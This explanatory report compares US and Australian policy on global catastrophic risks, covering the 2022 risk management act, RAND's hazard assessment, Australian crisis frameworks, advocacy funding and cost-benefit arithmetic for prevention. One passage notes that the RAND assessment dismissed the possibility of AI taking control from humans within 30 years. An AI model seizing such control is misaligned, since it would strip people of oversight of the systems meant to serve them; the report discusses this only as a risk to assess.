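# Government policy options for reducing global catastrophic risks in the United States and Australia

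## What the risks are and who is asking governments to act

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster large enough to damage human civilisation as a whole, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Scientists have studied some of these dangers for decades, but governments mostly dealt with them one at a time. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the federal government to assess these risks together and to plan for meeting civilians' basic needs. Australia has no equivalent law. Advocates in both countries want their governments to do more.

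The 2022 act put two definitions into US law. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Philosophers often use "existential" more broadly, to include a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The act also has a looser term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A national power failure lasting months might qualify, even if no other country lost power.

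Congress gave six examples of such threats. Each could reach global scale by a different route:

- **Severe global pandemics.** An infection that spreads before symptoms appear can reach every continent by air within weeks.
- **Nuclear war.** Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns on catastrophic risk, cites an estimate of five billion deaths.
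- **Asteroid and comet impacts.** A large impact throws up enough dust and soot to darken the sky well beyond the crater.
- **Supervolcanoes.** Sulphur and ash cool the climate for years. The eruption of Tambora in 1815, much smaller than a supereruption, starved roughly one person in a thousand worldwide by Good Ancestors' reckoning.
- **Sudden and severe changes to the climate.** Several grain-exporting regions could lose their crops in the same years.
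- **Emerging technologies.** An engineered organism, or a dangerous AI system that people can copy, need not stay in the country that made it. The act covers accidents as well as deliberate use.

Nuclear war, impacts and supereruptions could all cause abrupt sunlight reduction, a sudden loss of sunlight that cuts harvests worldwide.

### Why governments and markets underinvest

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Pandemic prevention is a global public good. A laboratory rule that prevents an outbreak in Boston also protects people in Brisbane, who pay nothing for it.

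Governments may be tempted to let other countries pay to reduce global risks, and a rough calculation suggests that the temptation is stronger for small countries. Suppose a measure costs C and averts expected harm B worldwide, and one country would bear a share s of that harm. The world gains if B exceeds C, but a government that counts only its own citizens will pay only if sB exceeds C. Based on population, Australia's share is about 0.3 per cent, so by this reasoning its government would reject any measure that returned less than about 300 times its cost. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so its threshold is about 25 times. The calculation is crude because rich countries have more money to lose and governments can bargain over who pays.

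Free-riding does less to explain why governments neglect preparedness, because grain stores and spare transformers mainly help the country that buys them. If governments skimp on those too, the cause is probably domestic politics.

Markets also give companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes. A company that prevents an epidemic cannot charge everyone it protected, and a company whose product killed millions would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. Sellers of made-to-order DNA, for example, can check orders and customers for signs of dangerous use (gene synthesis screening), but the checks cost money. The White House acknowledged in a November 2026 policy that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Major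 American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would bind the entire US market. They have an interest in burdening cheaper rivals, but their support also fits the theory that careful firms want safety rules to apply to everyone.

A minister who handles a flood well appears on the evening news, but voters cannot see the deaths avoided when one averts a pandemic. Short terms further weaken the incentive to prevent rare disasters. Australians elect a national government about every three years, so a disaster that strikes once a century has only about a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any one term. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years.

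Good Ancestors made a similar argument in a submission to the Australian government. Voters and journalists attend to fires, floods and storms because they have lived through them, and governments appoint leaders who handled those disasters well. The charity then multiplied likelihood by death toll to estimate the expected Australian deaths per year from each hazard:

| Hazard | Expected Australian deaths per year |
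|---|---|
| Cyclones | 4.3 |
| Bushfires | 7.5 |
| Floods | 16 |
| Heatwaves | 20 |
| Famine after a large eruption | 42 |
| Pandemics | 190 |
| Nuclear war | 7,000 to 156,000 |

Good Ancestors calls this the "crudest possible sketch", and the nuclear row is the least reliable. Its upper figure assumes a 1 per cent chance of war each year and that Australians would die at the same rate as everyone else, despite their distance from the likely targets. But the ranking does not depend on that row. Pandemics alone account for more deaths a year than cyclones, bushfires, floods and heatwaves, which together cause about 48. That comparison rests on only two pandemics, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19, so it is only suggestive. Spending has still favoured familiar hazards. In the first round of the Disaster Ready Fund, the national grant programme for disaster mitigation, no grant went to a project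 aimed at a catastrophic hazard, and about half the money went to bushfires.

### The two systems of government

American federal agencies work on some of these dangers. Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, described this work in an article urging Congress to pass the 2022 act. The Department of Health and Human Services prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids, the State Department handles arms control, and the Pentagon is building expertise on emerging technologies. Carson and Rogers objected that each agency has its own priorities and sense of urgency, and that nobody had ever assessed the risks together. Congress gave the job of assessing them together to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

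In an ordinary disaster, however, the states lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) explains that federal help is supplementary, and in almost all cases a president can declare a disaster only after a request. This arrangement works when one region suffers and the rest of the country can send help, but few places could send help if a catastrophe struck every state at once.

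Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, described FEMA as rebuilding after a year of upheaval, with states unsure what federal support they could count on. A panel that President Trump appointed has proposed an overhaul that would shift more of the burden to state and local agencies, according to the analysis in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. Members of both parties have backed a FEMA Act whose supporters told Congress that it would make aid easier to obtain, as Newhouse reported in *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (2026).

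The Congressional Research Service notes that lawmakers often attach laws on other subjects to the defence authorisation act, partly because they pass one every year. This gives advocates a route for their proposals. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law this way, as part of the defence act of 23 December 2022, but success is not guaranteed. The House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and with so thin a margin, a contested addition could cost the bill its majority.

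Australia is also a federation, in which the national government (the Commonwealth) shares power with six states and two mainland territories. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025) is the main guide to who does what in an emergency. States and territories respond first, and the Commonwealth adds money, coordination and national security capabilities. The Commonwealth does not always have to wait for a state to request help. Under the framework, it can decide that a crisis exceeds a state's capacity, after consulting the state where practicable. It can also declare a national emergency under a 2020 law.

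The framework sorts crises into four tiers by severity and complexity. Tier 4, "extreme to catastrophic", may result from any hazard or from several at once. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says such a crisis may overwhelm the country's systems and disable parts of government. The Prime Minister leads the response unless they delegate that role. The response is coordinated by the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), whose tools include a catastrophic crisis plan called AUSCATPLAN.

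Unlike the American definition, which is based on harm to the world, this category is based on harm to Australia. A run of cyclones that disabled several states might reach Tier 4 without being a global catastrophe. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2025), by the advocacy group Global Shield Australia, also defines catastrophic risk by damage to Australia beyond its existing capacity to respond. The framework covers preparedness, response and recovery but not prevention, so an official who wants to make a pandemic less likely has to look elsewhere in government.

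Private companies run much of what people need in a crisis. A separate Australian law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act), sets duties for operators of essential services and gives ministers "last resort" powers in serious incidents. *SoCI Act 2.0* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government has accepted in principle all six recommendations of an independent review and in 2026 consulted on 21 proposed changes.

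### The advocates and their funders

Global Shield is an international organisation campaigning for policies that address all catastrophic hazards together. It began with a $550,000 grant from six members of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, and from its catastrophic-risk fund, according to the charity's *Reducing global risks*. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, then recommended $2.32 million over two years for work initially focused on the United States and Australia.

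In September 2024 Global Shield hosted a summit on the 2022 act for members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND, a research institute. RAND then published an assessment of catastrophic risk that became the basis of the Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress. Founders Pledge also says that Global Shield worked with Congress to secure a new review of continuity planning, which covers how a government keeps performing its essential functions during and after a catastrophe. Founders Pledge funds Global Shield and so has reasons to present its work as a success, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much a lobbying group added to what legislators would have done anyway.

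Good Ancestors works only in Australia and has a smaller budget, which includes $582,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign for government action on advanced AI. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic case for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The Australian Government announced one on 25 November 2025. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) called it a great start but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and focus.

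Money for such work is scarce in Australia. Good Ancestors blames charity law and the lack of major philanthropy, and adds that most international funders concentrate on the United States. One exception is the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy that brought AI safety experts to Parliament House in May 2026 to meet the Deputy Prime Minister and other ministers.

Open Philanthropy categorised its grants to Good Ancestors under advanced AI, and its grants to Global Shield under AI and biosecurity. A donor's categories need not determine what an organisation does, and Good Ancestors' *Catastrophic Disasters* calls for more attention to nuclear war, space weather and interruptions to the food supply. But the two groups share a major funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with separate funders would be.

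In the United States, the cause's allies have had more standing than money. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the 2022 act, and Carson and Rogers, who have national security credentials, supported it. Humanity Forward, another American advocacy group, has urged senators from both parties to start work on renewing nuclear treaties.

### The all-hazards approach

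An all-hazards approach means preparing for the effects that many disasters share, such as loss of power or food, rather than for each disaster separately. Emergency managers have long used it for storms and earthquakes. Rumtin Sepasspour, a co-founder of Global Shield who once worked in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, has extended it to global catastrophe. Sepasspour (2023) argued in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* that the threats share drivers, such as geopolitical competition and technological advance, and pose similar difficulties for policymakers. His longer report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, develops policies based on this approach. That report, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments miss chances to address several risks together when they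 take one at a time.

The argument is more persuasive about shared effects than about shared causes. A country that could feed itself through two summers of reduced sunlight would be better placed after a nuclear war, an asteroid or comet impact, or a supereruption. Shared causes are harder to act on. For example, rivalry between great powers may well contribute to both nuclear danger and reckless AI development, but no agency can end that rivalry through regulation.

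Specialists can reasonably reply that each hazard needs its own experts. Knowing how to deflect an asteroid is of little use in a vaccine trial, and American agencies have good reason to divide the work as they do. Even Global Shield Australia partly agrees, accepting in its submission on the SOCI Act that natural disasters, supply chain disruptions and physical attacks each raise different considerations for the use of emergency powers.

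Separating prevention from preparedness resolves much of the disagreement. Prevention is nearly always specific to a hazard. DNA screening, for example, doesn't reduce the risk from nuclear warheads. Preparedness is more general, because after any catastrophe people mainly need food, water, power and a working government. The remaining dispute is over how to divide budgets between the two, and the answer differs by hazard. Early detection and deflection might remove most of the danger from asteroids, but nobody knows how to stop a supereruption, so preparedness is the only option there.

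Governments may also say they plan for all hazards while keeping their old practices. Australia's crisis framework lists an all-hazards approach as a principle, but Good Ancestors points out that the Disaster Ready Fund and the national framework for disaster risk reduction cover only "natural hazards", and that the fund excludes pandemics. Australia has tended to plan for common disasters and adapt those plans when something worse happens. If most expected deaths come from rare events, as the charity's sketch suggests, planners should start with those events.

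### The main measures and where they stand

| Measure | Leading proposers | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National assessment of catastrophic risk | Portman and Peters; Carson and Rogers; Global Shield Australia | Legal duty since December 2022; report to Congress drew on RAND's work | No statutory duty as of December 2025 |
| A lead institution | Portman and Peters; Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Homeland Security and FEMA coordinate the assessment; FEMA Act before Congress in July 2026 | Prime Minister leads and NEMA coordinates in a Tier 4 crisis |
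| Gene synthesis screening | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Policy of 5 November 2026 binds recipients of federal life-sciences funding, in full from October 2027; wider bills pending in both chambers | No general legal mandate as of 2025 |
| AI safety institute | Good Ancestors; Australians for AI Safety | Set up under the Commerce Department after a 2023 announcement; now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Announced 25 November 2025 |
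| Nuclear arms control | Humanity Forward | New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 | Holds no nuclear weapons |
| Emergency powers over infrastructure | Global Shield Australia | Powers lie in several statutes, among them the Defense Production Act | SOCI Act in force; consultation on 21 changes closed on 31 July 2026 |
| Plans to keep government working and people supplied | Portman and Peters; Global Shield | Legal duty to write a catastrophic incident annex; Congress has also ordered a review of continuity plans | NEMA maintains AUSCATPLAN |

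## Assessing catastrophic risk at national level

A government needs some idea of how likely pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanic eruptions are, and how much damage each would do, before it can sensibly divide its money between these risks. The US government is legally required to assess them. Australia's government has studied particular dangers, such as climate change, but has no such legal duty.

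### What the US act requires

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to involve much of the rest of the government in the assessment. The U.S. Code's list of officials whose senior representatives take part has sixteen entries, including the national security adviser, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and the heads of NASA and the FBI. The list omits the Secretary of Agriculture, although famine could cause many of the deaths after a nuclear war or a supereruption. It also omits the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security may add others, and must regularly consult experts on each hazard.

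The resulting report goes to four committees of Congress. It must include:

- expert estimates of the cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- the same two estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
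- a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years
- an account of what limits the assessment, and proposals for doing it better.

The law's exemption for estimates that are not feasible or credible applies only to individual threats. Read literally, the law requires a figure for the cumulative risk, however hard that figure is to produce.

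Estimating the likelihood and consequences of a risk separately is useful because prevention reduces likelihood and preparedness reduces consequences. A single score would not show which of the two a government could change.

The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and the department owes Congress another every ten years.

### From a yearly chance to a 30-year one

Researchers often express these risks as a chance per year, so anyone using the act's 30-year period has to convert them. If the chance of a disaster in any one year is p, the chance of avoiding it for that year is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding it for 30 years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30 times. For a yearly chance of 1 per cent:

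1 − (1 − 0.01)^30 = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, or 26 per cent

Multiplying 1 per cent by 30 gives 30 per cent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which the disaster happens more than once. The shortcut is accurate enough for very small chances.

The mathematician Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, within a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. Over 30 years, that range implies a cumulative chance of between 9 and 60 per cent, so a nuclear war within a young official's working life could be anywhere from unlikely to more likely than not.

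The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. These assumptions are reasonable for asteroids but much less so for nuclear war, because a crisis or a treaty can change the chance quickly. If an analyst thinks 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent are equally plausible values for p, the right method is to convert each to a 30-year chance and then average the results, which gives 34 per cent. Averaging before converting gives 39 per cent instead.

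### RAND's assessment for Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the first assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified research on six hazards, searching for work published in English between January 2013 and September 2023. Their search of one large academic database returned 251 articles on extreme climate change, 178 on asteroids and comets, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes.

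A separate team assessed each hazard, and all the teams answered the same questions: how the disaster could happen, what its effects would be, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is changing and what governments could do. As well as deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, economies, governments, and people's health and control over their lives. Willis and colleagues reasoned that an event could kill relatively few people and still stop organised society from functioning.

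The table gives the main likelihood figures they reported. The third column converts them with the formula above.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Over 30 years | Trend in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | 0.2 per cent | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km wide about every 10 million years | 0.0003 per cent | Constant or falling |
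| Nuclear war | Hellman's 1 per cent a year, among other estimates | 26 per cent | Rising |
| Severe pandemics | Influenza as deadly as in 1918: under 0.02 per cent a year | Under 0.6 per cent | Rising |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: 1 per cent or less this century | Not comparable | Rising |
| AI | No estimate; surveys of researchers only | None | Rising, by an uncertain amount |

The best figures are for the two natural hazards, supereruptions and asteroid impacts. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest in New Zealand 26,000 years ago, though erosion has probably destroyed the traces of others. Asteroid researchers have a record of past impacts and can observe objects near Earth. NASA has tested one method of deflecting asteroids.

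For nuclear war, the assessment reproduces other people's estimates, which vary widely. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4 per cent, while successful generalist forecasters put it at 0.83 per cent. Hellman's figure implies about 26 per cent over a similar period, but it is for a large nuclear war, which is a broader category. Willis and colleagues concluded that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. The indirect deaths are much harder to predict than the effects of blast and radiation.

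The pandemic figure in the table covers only influenza, and it implies that a flu as deadly as that of 1918 occurs less than once every 5,000 years, although one occurred little more than a century ago. Better medicine may partly justify the low estimate. The figure also excludes laboratory accidents. Willis and colleagues cite a published estimate that accidents in certain kinds of pathogen research have a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year, or 0.5 to 21 per cent over 30 years. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence on which to judge accidents or deliberately engineered diseases.

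They were more sceptical than many campaigners that climate change would be catastrophic. Current emissions point to warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100. They adopted no threshold of their own for a catastrophe, but cited one, the death of a quarter of the population, and found no published study suggesting that a single climate event could kill that many. They were less sure about indirect effects. Estimates of the yearly chance that harvests will fail in several major grain regions at once range from 0.25 to 50 per cent, depending on the crop and region, which is too wide to plan with.

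### Where RAND declined to give numbers

Willis and colleagues chose not to make probabilities the main product of their work because evidence is sparse for several of the hazards, and they doubted that polling experts would help when a hazard is new or poorly understood. They also objected to ranking such different hazards on one scale, which they thought would hide more than it showed. Describing how each disaster might unfold can also show officials where to intervene.

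But the act asked for estimates, and officials who set budgets will use probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. An agency that spends nothing on a hazard has in effect treated the risk as close to zero. Publishing a wide range would at least let others challenge that judgement. Analysts could also use the range in a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it should prevent.

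The lack of numbers did the most harm in the assessment of AI. The assessment treats AI mainly as something that could worsen other risks, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by giving a military commander a false warning of attack. It cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 2 to 5 per cent. But Willis and colleagues dismissed the possibility of AI taking control from humans within 30 years, saying there was no compelling evidence it could happen. That is hard to reconcile with their warning elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the event has a low probability.

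They also judged that response and recovery did not apply to AI, because the ways it might cause a catastrophe are so uncertain. An all-hazards planner would disagree, because the plans for supplying people would be much the same whether an AI system or a solar storm disabled the power grid.

### What the assessment recommended

Willis and colleagues sorted hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is. For local, well-understood hazards, such as a small asteroid or the ashfall near a volcano, they advised governments to use existing emergency plans. For global hazards, they called for more international cooperation. For poorly understood hazards, they recommended testing plans against many scenarios instead of looking for a single best plan. They also wanted a larger, coordinated programme of federal research.

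This general advice is sensible, but it sets no budgets or deadlines and seldom names the agency that should act. A government following it by writing plans first where the evidence is good will also start with the least catastrophic hazards, because small, frequent disasters leave the most data. Willis and colleagues warned against looking for solutions only where the evidence is easiest to find. Their best answer is to favour measures that work against many hazards, such as civil defence and stronger public institutions, since these are worth having even if the estimates for any one hazard are badly wrong.

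### What the department did with it

The department published the assessment around the end of October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (2024), an article in The Honest Broker newsletter. That was about ten months after the legal deadline.

RAND intended the work as a foundation for the act's other requirements, chiefly the catastrophic incident annex, which is to set out how to keep civilians safe and supplied. It does not represent the department's views. Congress asked for a cumulative risk figure and a comprehensive list of hazards, but Willis and colleagues gave no such figure and covered six hazards. If the department's report to Congress didn't supply the figure and the full list, it didn't meet the act's requirements.

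The act also does not require any agency to make catastrophes less likely. The steps that follow the assessment are the annex and a national exercise to test it, and both concern looking after people once a catastrophe has happened. An early version of the bill would have created an interagency committee that might have taken on prevention, but Congress dropped the committee.

### Is ten years too long?

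For supervolcanoes, a report every ten years is plenty. A hazard that returns every 15,000 years won't look very different in 2033.

If the department waits for the legal deadline, Congress will not get another assessment until December 2033, which is far too long a gap for AI. RAND's literature search closed in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and much of its evidence on chatbots comes from that first year. The examples include a lawyer who filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a 2023 RAND study in which a chatbot misunderstood how to choose and obtain a pathogen for a weapon. Today's leading models are much more capable, so those failures are weak evidence about present risk.

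Nuclear risk can also change quickly. Willis and colleagues wrote their assessment before New START expired, and warned that the treaty might not be replaced. Officials reading the assessment now have to work out for themselves how the expiry affects the risk.

Assessing every hazard every year would waste effort because most findings would stay the same. Congress could keep the ten-year report and add a short update every year or two on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It could also require an update after specified events, such as the end of a major treaty. The law sets only a minimum frequency, so the department could publish these updates without waiting for Congress. Frequent updates would be more useful if they included numerical estimates, however rough, because readers would notice if an estimate doubled but could miss the same change if both reports called the risk "deeply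 uncertain".

### An audit of a simpler assessment

FEMA's National Risk Index scores every American county on 18 natural hazards, such as floods and earthquakes. It combines expected yearly losses with measures of how vulnerable and resilient each community is. The loss estimates are based mostly on how often each hazard has occurred in the past, so the method would not work for disasters that have never happened.

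The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the index in September 2026. Its report, *Disaster Risk* (2026), credits FEMA with consulting about 80 technical experts on the design and with publishing its methods and their limits. But FEMA had not worked out what local officials would need in order to use the scores. Some emergency managers told the auditors that the index had little value and that they weren't sure how it fitted into their planning. GAO interviewed few managers and doesn't treat their views as representative, but FEMA officials acknowledged that they had not focused on helping planners apply the results.

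GAO also found a weakness in how FEMA checked the scores. In late 2025, FEMA changed its source of data on social vulnerability, partly to fit the administration's priorities, although one of its own expert groups had earlier judged the new source unsuitable. FEMA found that the switch changed the vulnerability ratings of more than half of counties, but it did not run a sensitivity analysis to measure how much this change alone affected their overall risk scores.

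A catastrophic risk assessment needs that test even more because its inputs are much less certain. The people setting priorities ought to know if doubling one doubtful assumption moves a hazard from fifth place to first.

### The gap in Australia

Australian law leaves much of the assessment of infrastructure risk to private companies. Under the SOCI Act, the operator of a power station or a port assesses dangers to its own assets. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025) points out that no operator can see how several failures might combine. For example, a port may have a good plan for losing power, and a power company a good plan for losing fuel deliveries, but both plans could fail if the fuel arrives through that port. Only the national government can examine the whole system.

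Australia already does some national risk assessment. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, in the Department of Home Affairs, publishes an annual review that ranks some threats by plausibility and damage. But no law requires a regular, forward-looking assessment. Global Shield Australia proposes adding this requirement to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (SOCI Act). At least every three years, the head of the department would have to prepare a National Critical Infrastructure Risk Assessment focused on catastrophic and cascading failures. It would draw on companies' risk programmes, intelligence and outside experts, and would have classified and public versions. Infrastructure operators would have to take it into account in their own plans.

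The proposal has practical advantages because it builds on an existing law and review, and the companies already collect much of the information. A three-year cycle also suits AI better than a ten-year one. But the proposal covers only infrastructure. It would address a pandemic mainly through the effects on hospitals and supply chains, and it might not address the chance of a nuclear war at all.

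Some advocates want an Australian version of the US act, which would cover the hazards themselves. It could also examine questions that US officials have no reason to study, such as how Australia would fare after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, far from the explosions but cut off from imported fuel and medicine. An official study could replace Good Ancestors' assumption that Australians would die at the same rate as everyone else, which is probably too pessimistic. If Parliament copied the US law, it could improve on it by shortening the interval between assessments, including the agriculture department and requiring ministers to respond.

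Advocates have also called for intelligence agencies to cover catastrophic risks. RAND used only unclassified material, so it could not draw on classified information about foreign weapons programmes or attempts to steal AI models. Intelligence analysts could add this information, and they are used to making judgements from incomplete evidence. They have less to offer on volcanoes or crop failures, where the best knowledge is already public. Giving intelligence agencies the lead would also make publication less likely. In 2022 Australia's Office of National Intelligence assessed the security threats from climate change, and the government declined to publish the assessment.

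### The British register

The United Kingdom publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment. According to Global Shield Australia, the 2025 edition covers 89 risks under nine themes. Officials judge the likelihood and impact of each risk, often using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and plot the results on one chart, where readers can compare a pandemic with an earthquake or a terrorist attack.

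The British chart makes it easy to set priorities but gives little detail on how a disaster would unfold, while RAND's assessment explains each hazard at length without ranking them. An Australian assessment should probably do both. However, a "reasonable" worst case may leave out the extreme outcomes that matter most for catastrophic risk. A pandemic scenario modelled on COVID-19 would be of little use in planning for an engineered disease many times deadlier.

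Likelihood alone is a poor guide to which risks on such charts should come first, as the figures that Willis and colleagues collected show. An asteroid about 30 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city, reaches Earth roughly once a century, a yearly chance of about 1 per cent. Hellman's figure for nuclear war is the same. But most such asteroids would come down over ocean or thinly populated land, while a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Even very rare events can matter more than common ones. If a supereruption killed a billion people, a purely illustrative number, its expected toll would be about 67,000 deaths a year, even with 15,000 years between eruptions.

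Publishing a register carries some risk, because a detailed account of weak points in the power grid would help an attacker. Producing separate classified and public versions mostly solves this. Keeping the whole assessment secret is worse, because companies and state governments cannot prepare for dangers they have not been told about, outside experts cannot correct mistakes, and ministers can ignore the findings without anyone noticing.

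### Whether assessments change decisions

The Australian government published its National Climate Risk Assessment and a national adaptation plan in September 2025. Three days later, it announced a target of cutting emissions by 62 to 70 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035.

The assessment probably did not influence the target, despite the timing. The Climate Change Authority, which advises the government on targets, had been working on its advice for more than a year. The final target was slightly weaker than the range of 65 to 75 per cent that the Authority had floated in 2024, before the assessment appeared. The findings may have helped ministers defend their choice in public, which has some value. Evidence of influence would be stronger if officials could trace a change in building rules or in spending on flood defences to a particular finding.

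Climate change is also an easier case than most because Australia already had a minister, an advisory body and a target-setting process that could use the assessment's results. The government would have far fewer established ways to act on an assessment of engineered pandemics or abrupt sunlight reduction.

A legal duty to respond could make up for some of that. Ministers would have to say within a fixed period which findings they accepted, what they would do about each and who would pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the National Risk Index shows roughly how this works. The Department of Homeland Security accepted two of the three recommendations and promised to act on both by the end of 2027. It rejected the call for consistent sensitivity analysis, arguing that this was unnecessary because it planned no further updates. GAO replied that data the government still publishes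 must meet federal quality standards, and kept the recommendation open. GAO could not force the department to accept the recommendation, but members of Congress can now read both arguments and decide whether to pursue the matter.

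## Working out how much prevention is worth

Once a government has even a rough probability for a catastrophe, it can ask what it should pay to lower that probability. Officials already use cost-benefit analysis to answer this kind of question for seat belts and workplace safety. For a measure that saves lives, the calculation is:

benefit = population × reduction in each person's chance of dying × value of a statistical life

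The measure passes if the benefit exceeds the cost.

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government uses to value preventing one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from surveys, what buyers pay for safer products, and the wages people give up for safer jobs.

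The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes. Australia's figure is A$5.9 million, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026). The office raised a 2007 estimate in line with wages, and it acknowledges that the underlying research is dated. The gap between the two countries' figures therefore reflects different studies as well as different incomes.

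### The same measure in two countries

The table is based on a hypothetical measure that costs US$5 billion and cuts everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. It uses rounded populations, ignores delay, and assumes an Australian dollar is worth about two-thirds of a US dollar.

| Step | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 340 million | 28 million |
| Expected deaths averted | 3,400 | 280 |
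| Value of a statistical life | US$14.2 million | A$5.9 million |
| Total benefit | US$48 billion | A$1.65 billion (US$1.1 billion) |
| Benefit per resident | US$142 | A$59 |
| Return on each US dollar spent | US$9.70 | 22 cents |

The United States should buy the measure even if no other country contributes, but Australia should not buy it alone. Australia's total benefit is about 44 times smaller, mostly because it has a twelfth of the population.

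The disadvantage applies to measures that cost the same however many people they protect, such as a space telescope or a new vaccine technology. Food reserves and protective masks cost a small country less because it needs fewer of them. An Australian programme that achieved the same reduction in risk for A$20 per resident would return almost A$3 for every dollar spent.

Australia can also share the fixed costs. If the two countries split the US$5 billion in proportion to their benefits, Australia would pay about US$110 million and get the same return as the United States. But an American government acting on its own figures would pay the full amount anyway, so Australia has the strongest case for contributing to measures that wouldn't happen, or would happen later, without its money.

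Real analyses also discount benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. The Office of Impact Analysis illustrates this with an imaginary safety rule that prevents 24 workplace deaths over nine years and costs industry A$24 million. The rule's net benefit would be about A$117 million without discounting, but falls to A$85.7 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent a year. The same rate roughly halves the benefit of averting a catastrophe ten years from now.

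### The argument that governments already spend too little

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied this method to catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025). They concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for future generations, would justify spending much more on prevention than the United States does now.

They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They based the risk mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent for a single decade. On those numbers, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

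Shulman and Thornley then proposed a package of measures, including better protective equipment, laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They projected that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe of the size they defined would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 points:

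330 million × 0.00055 = 181,500 expected American deaths averted

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

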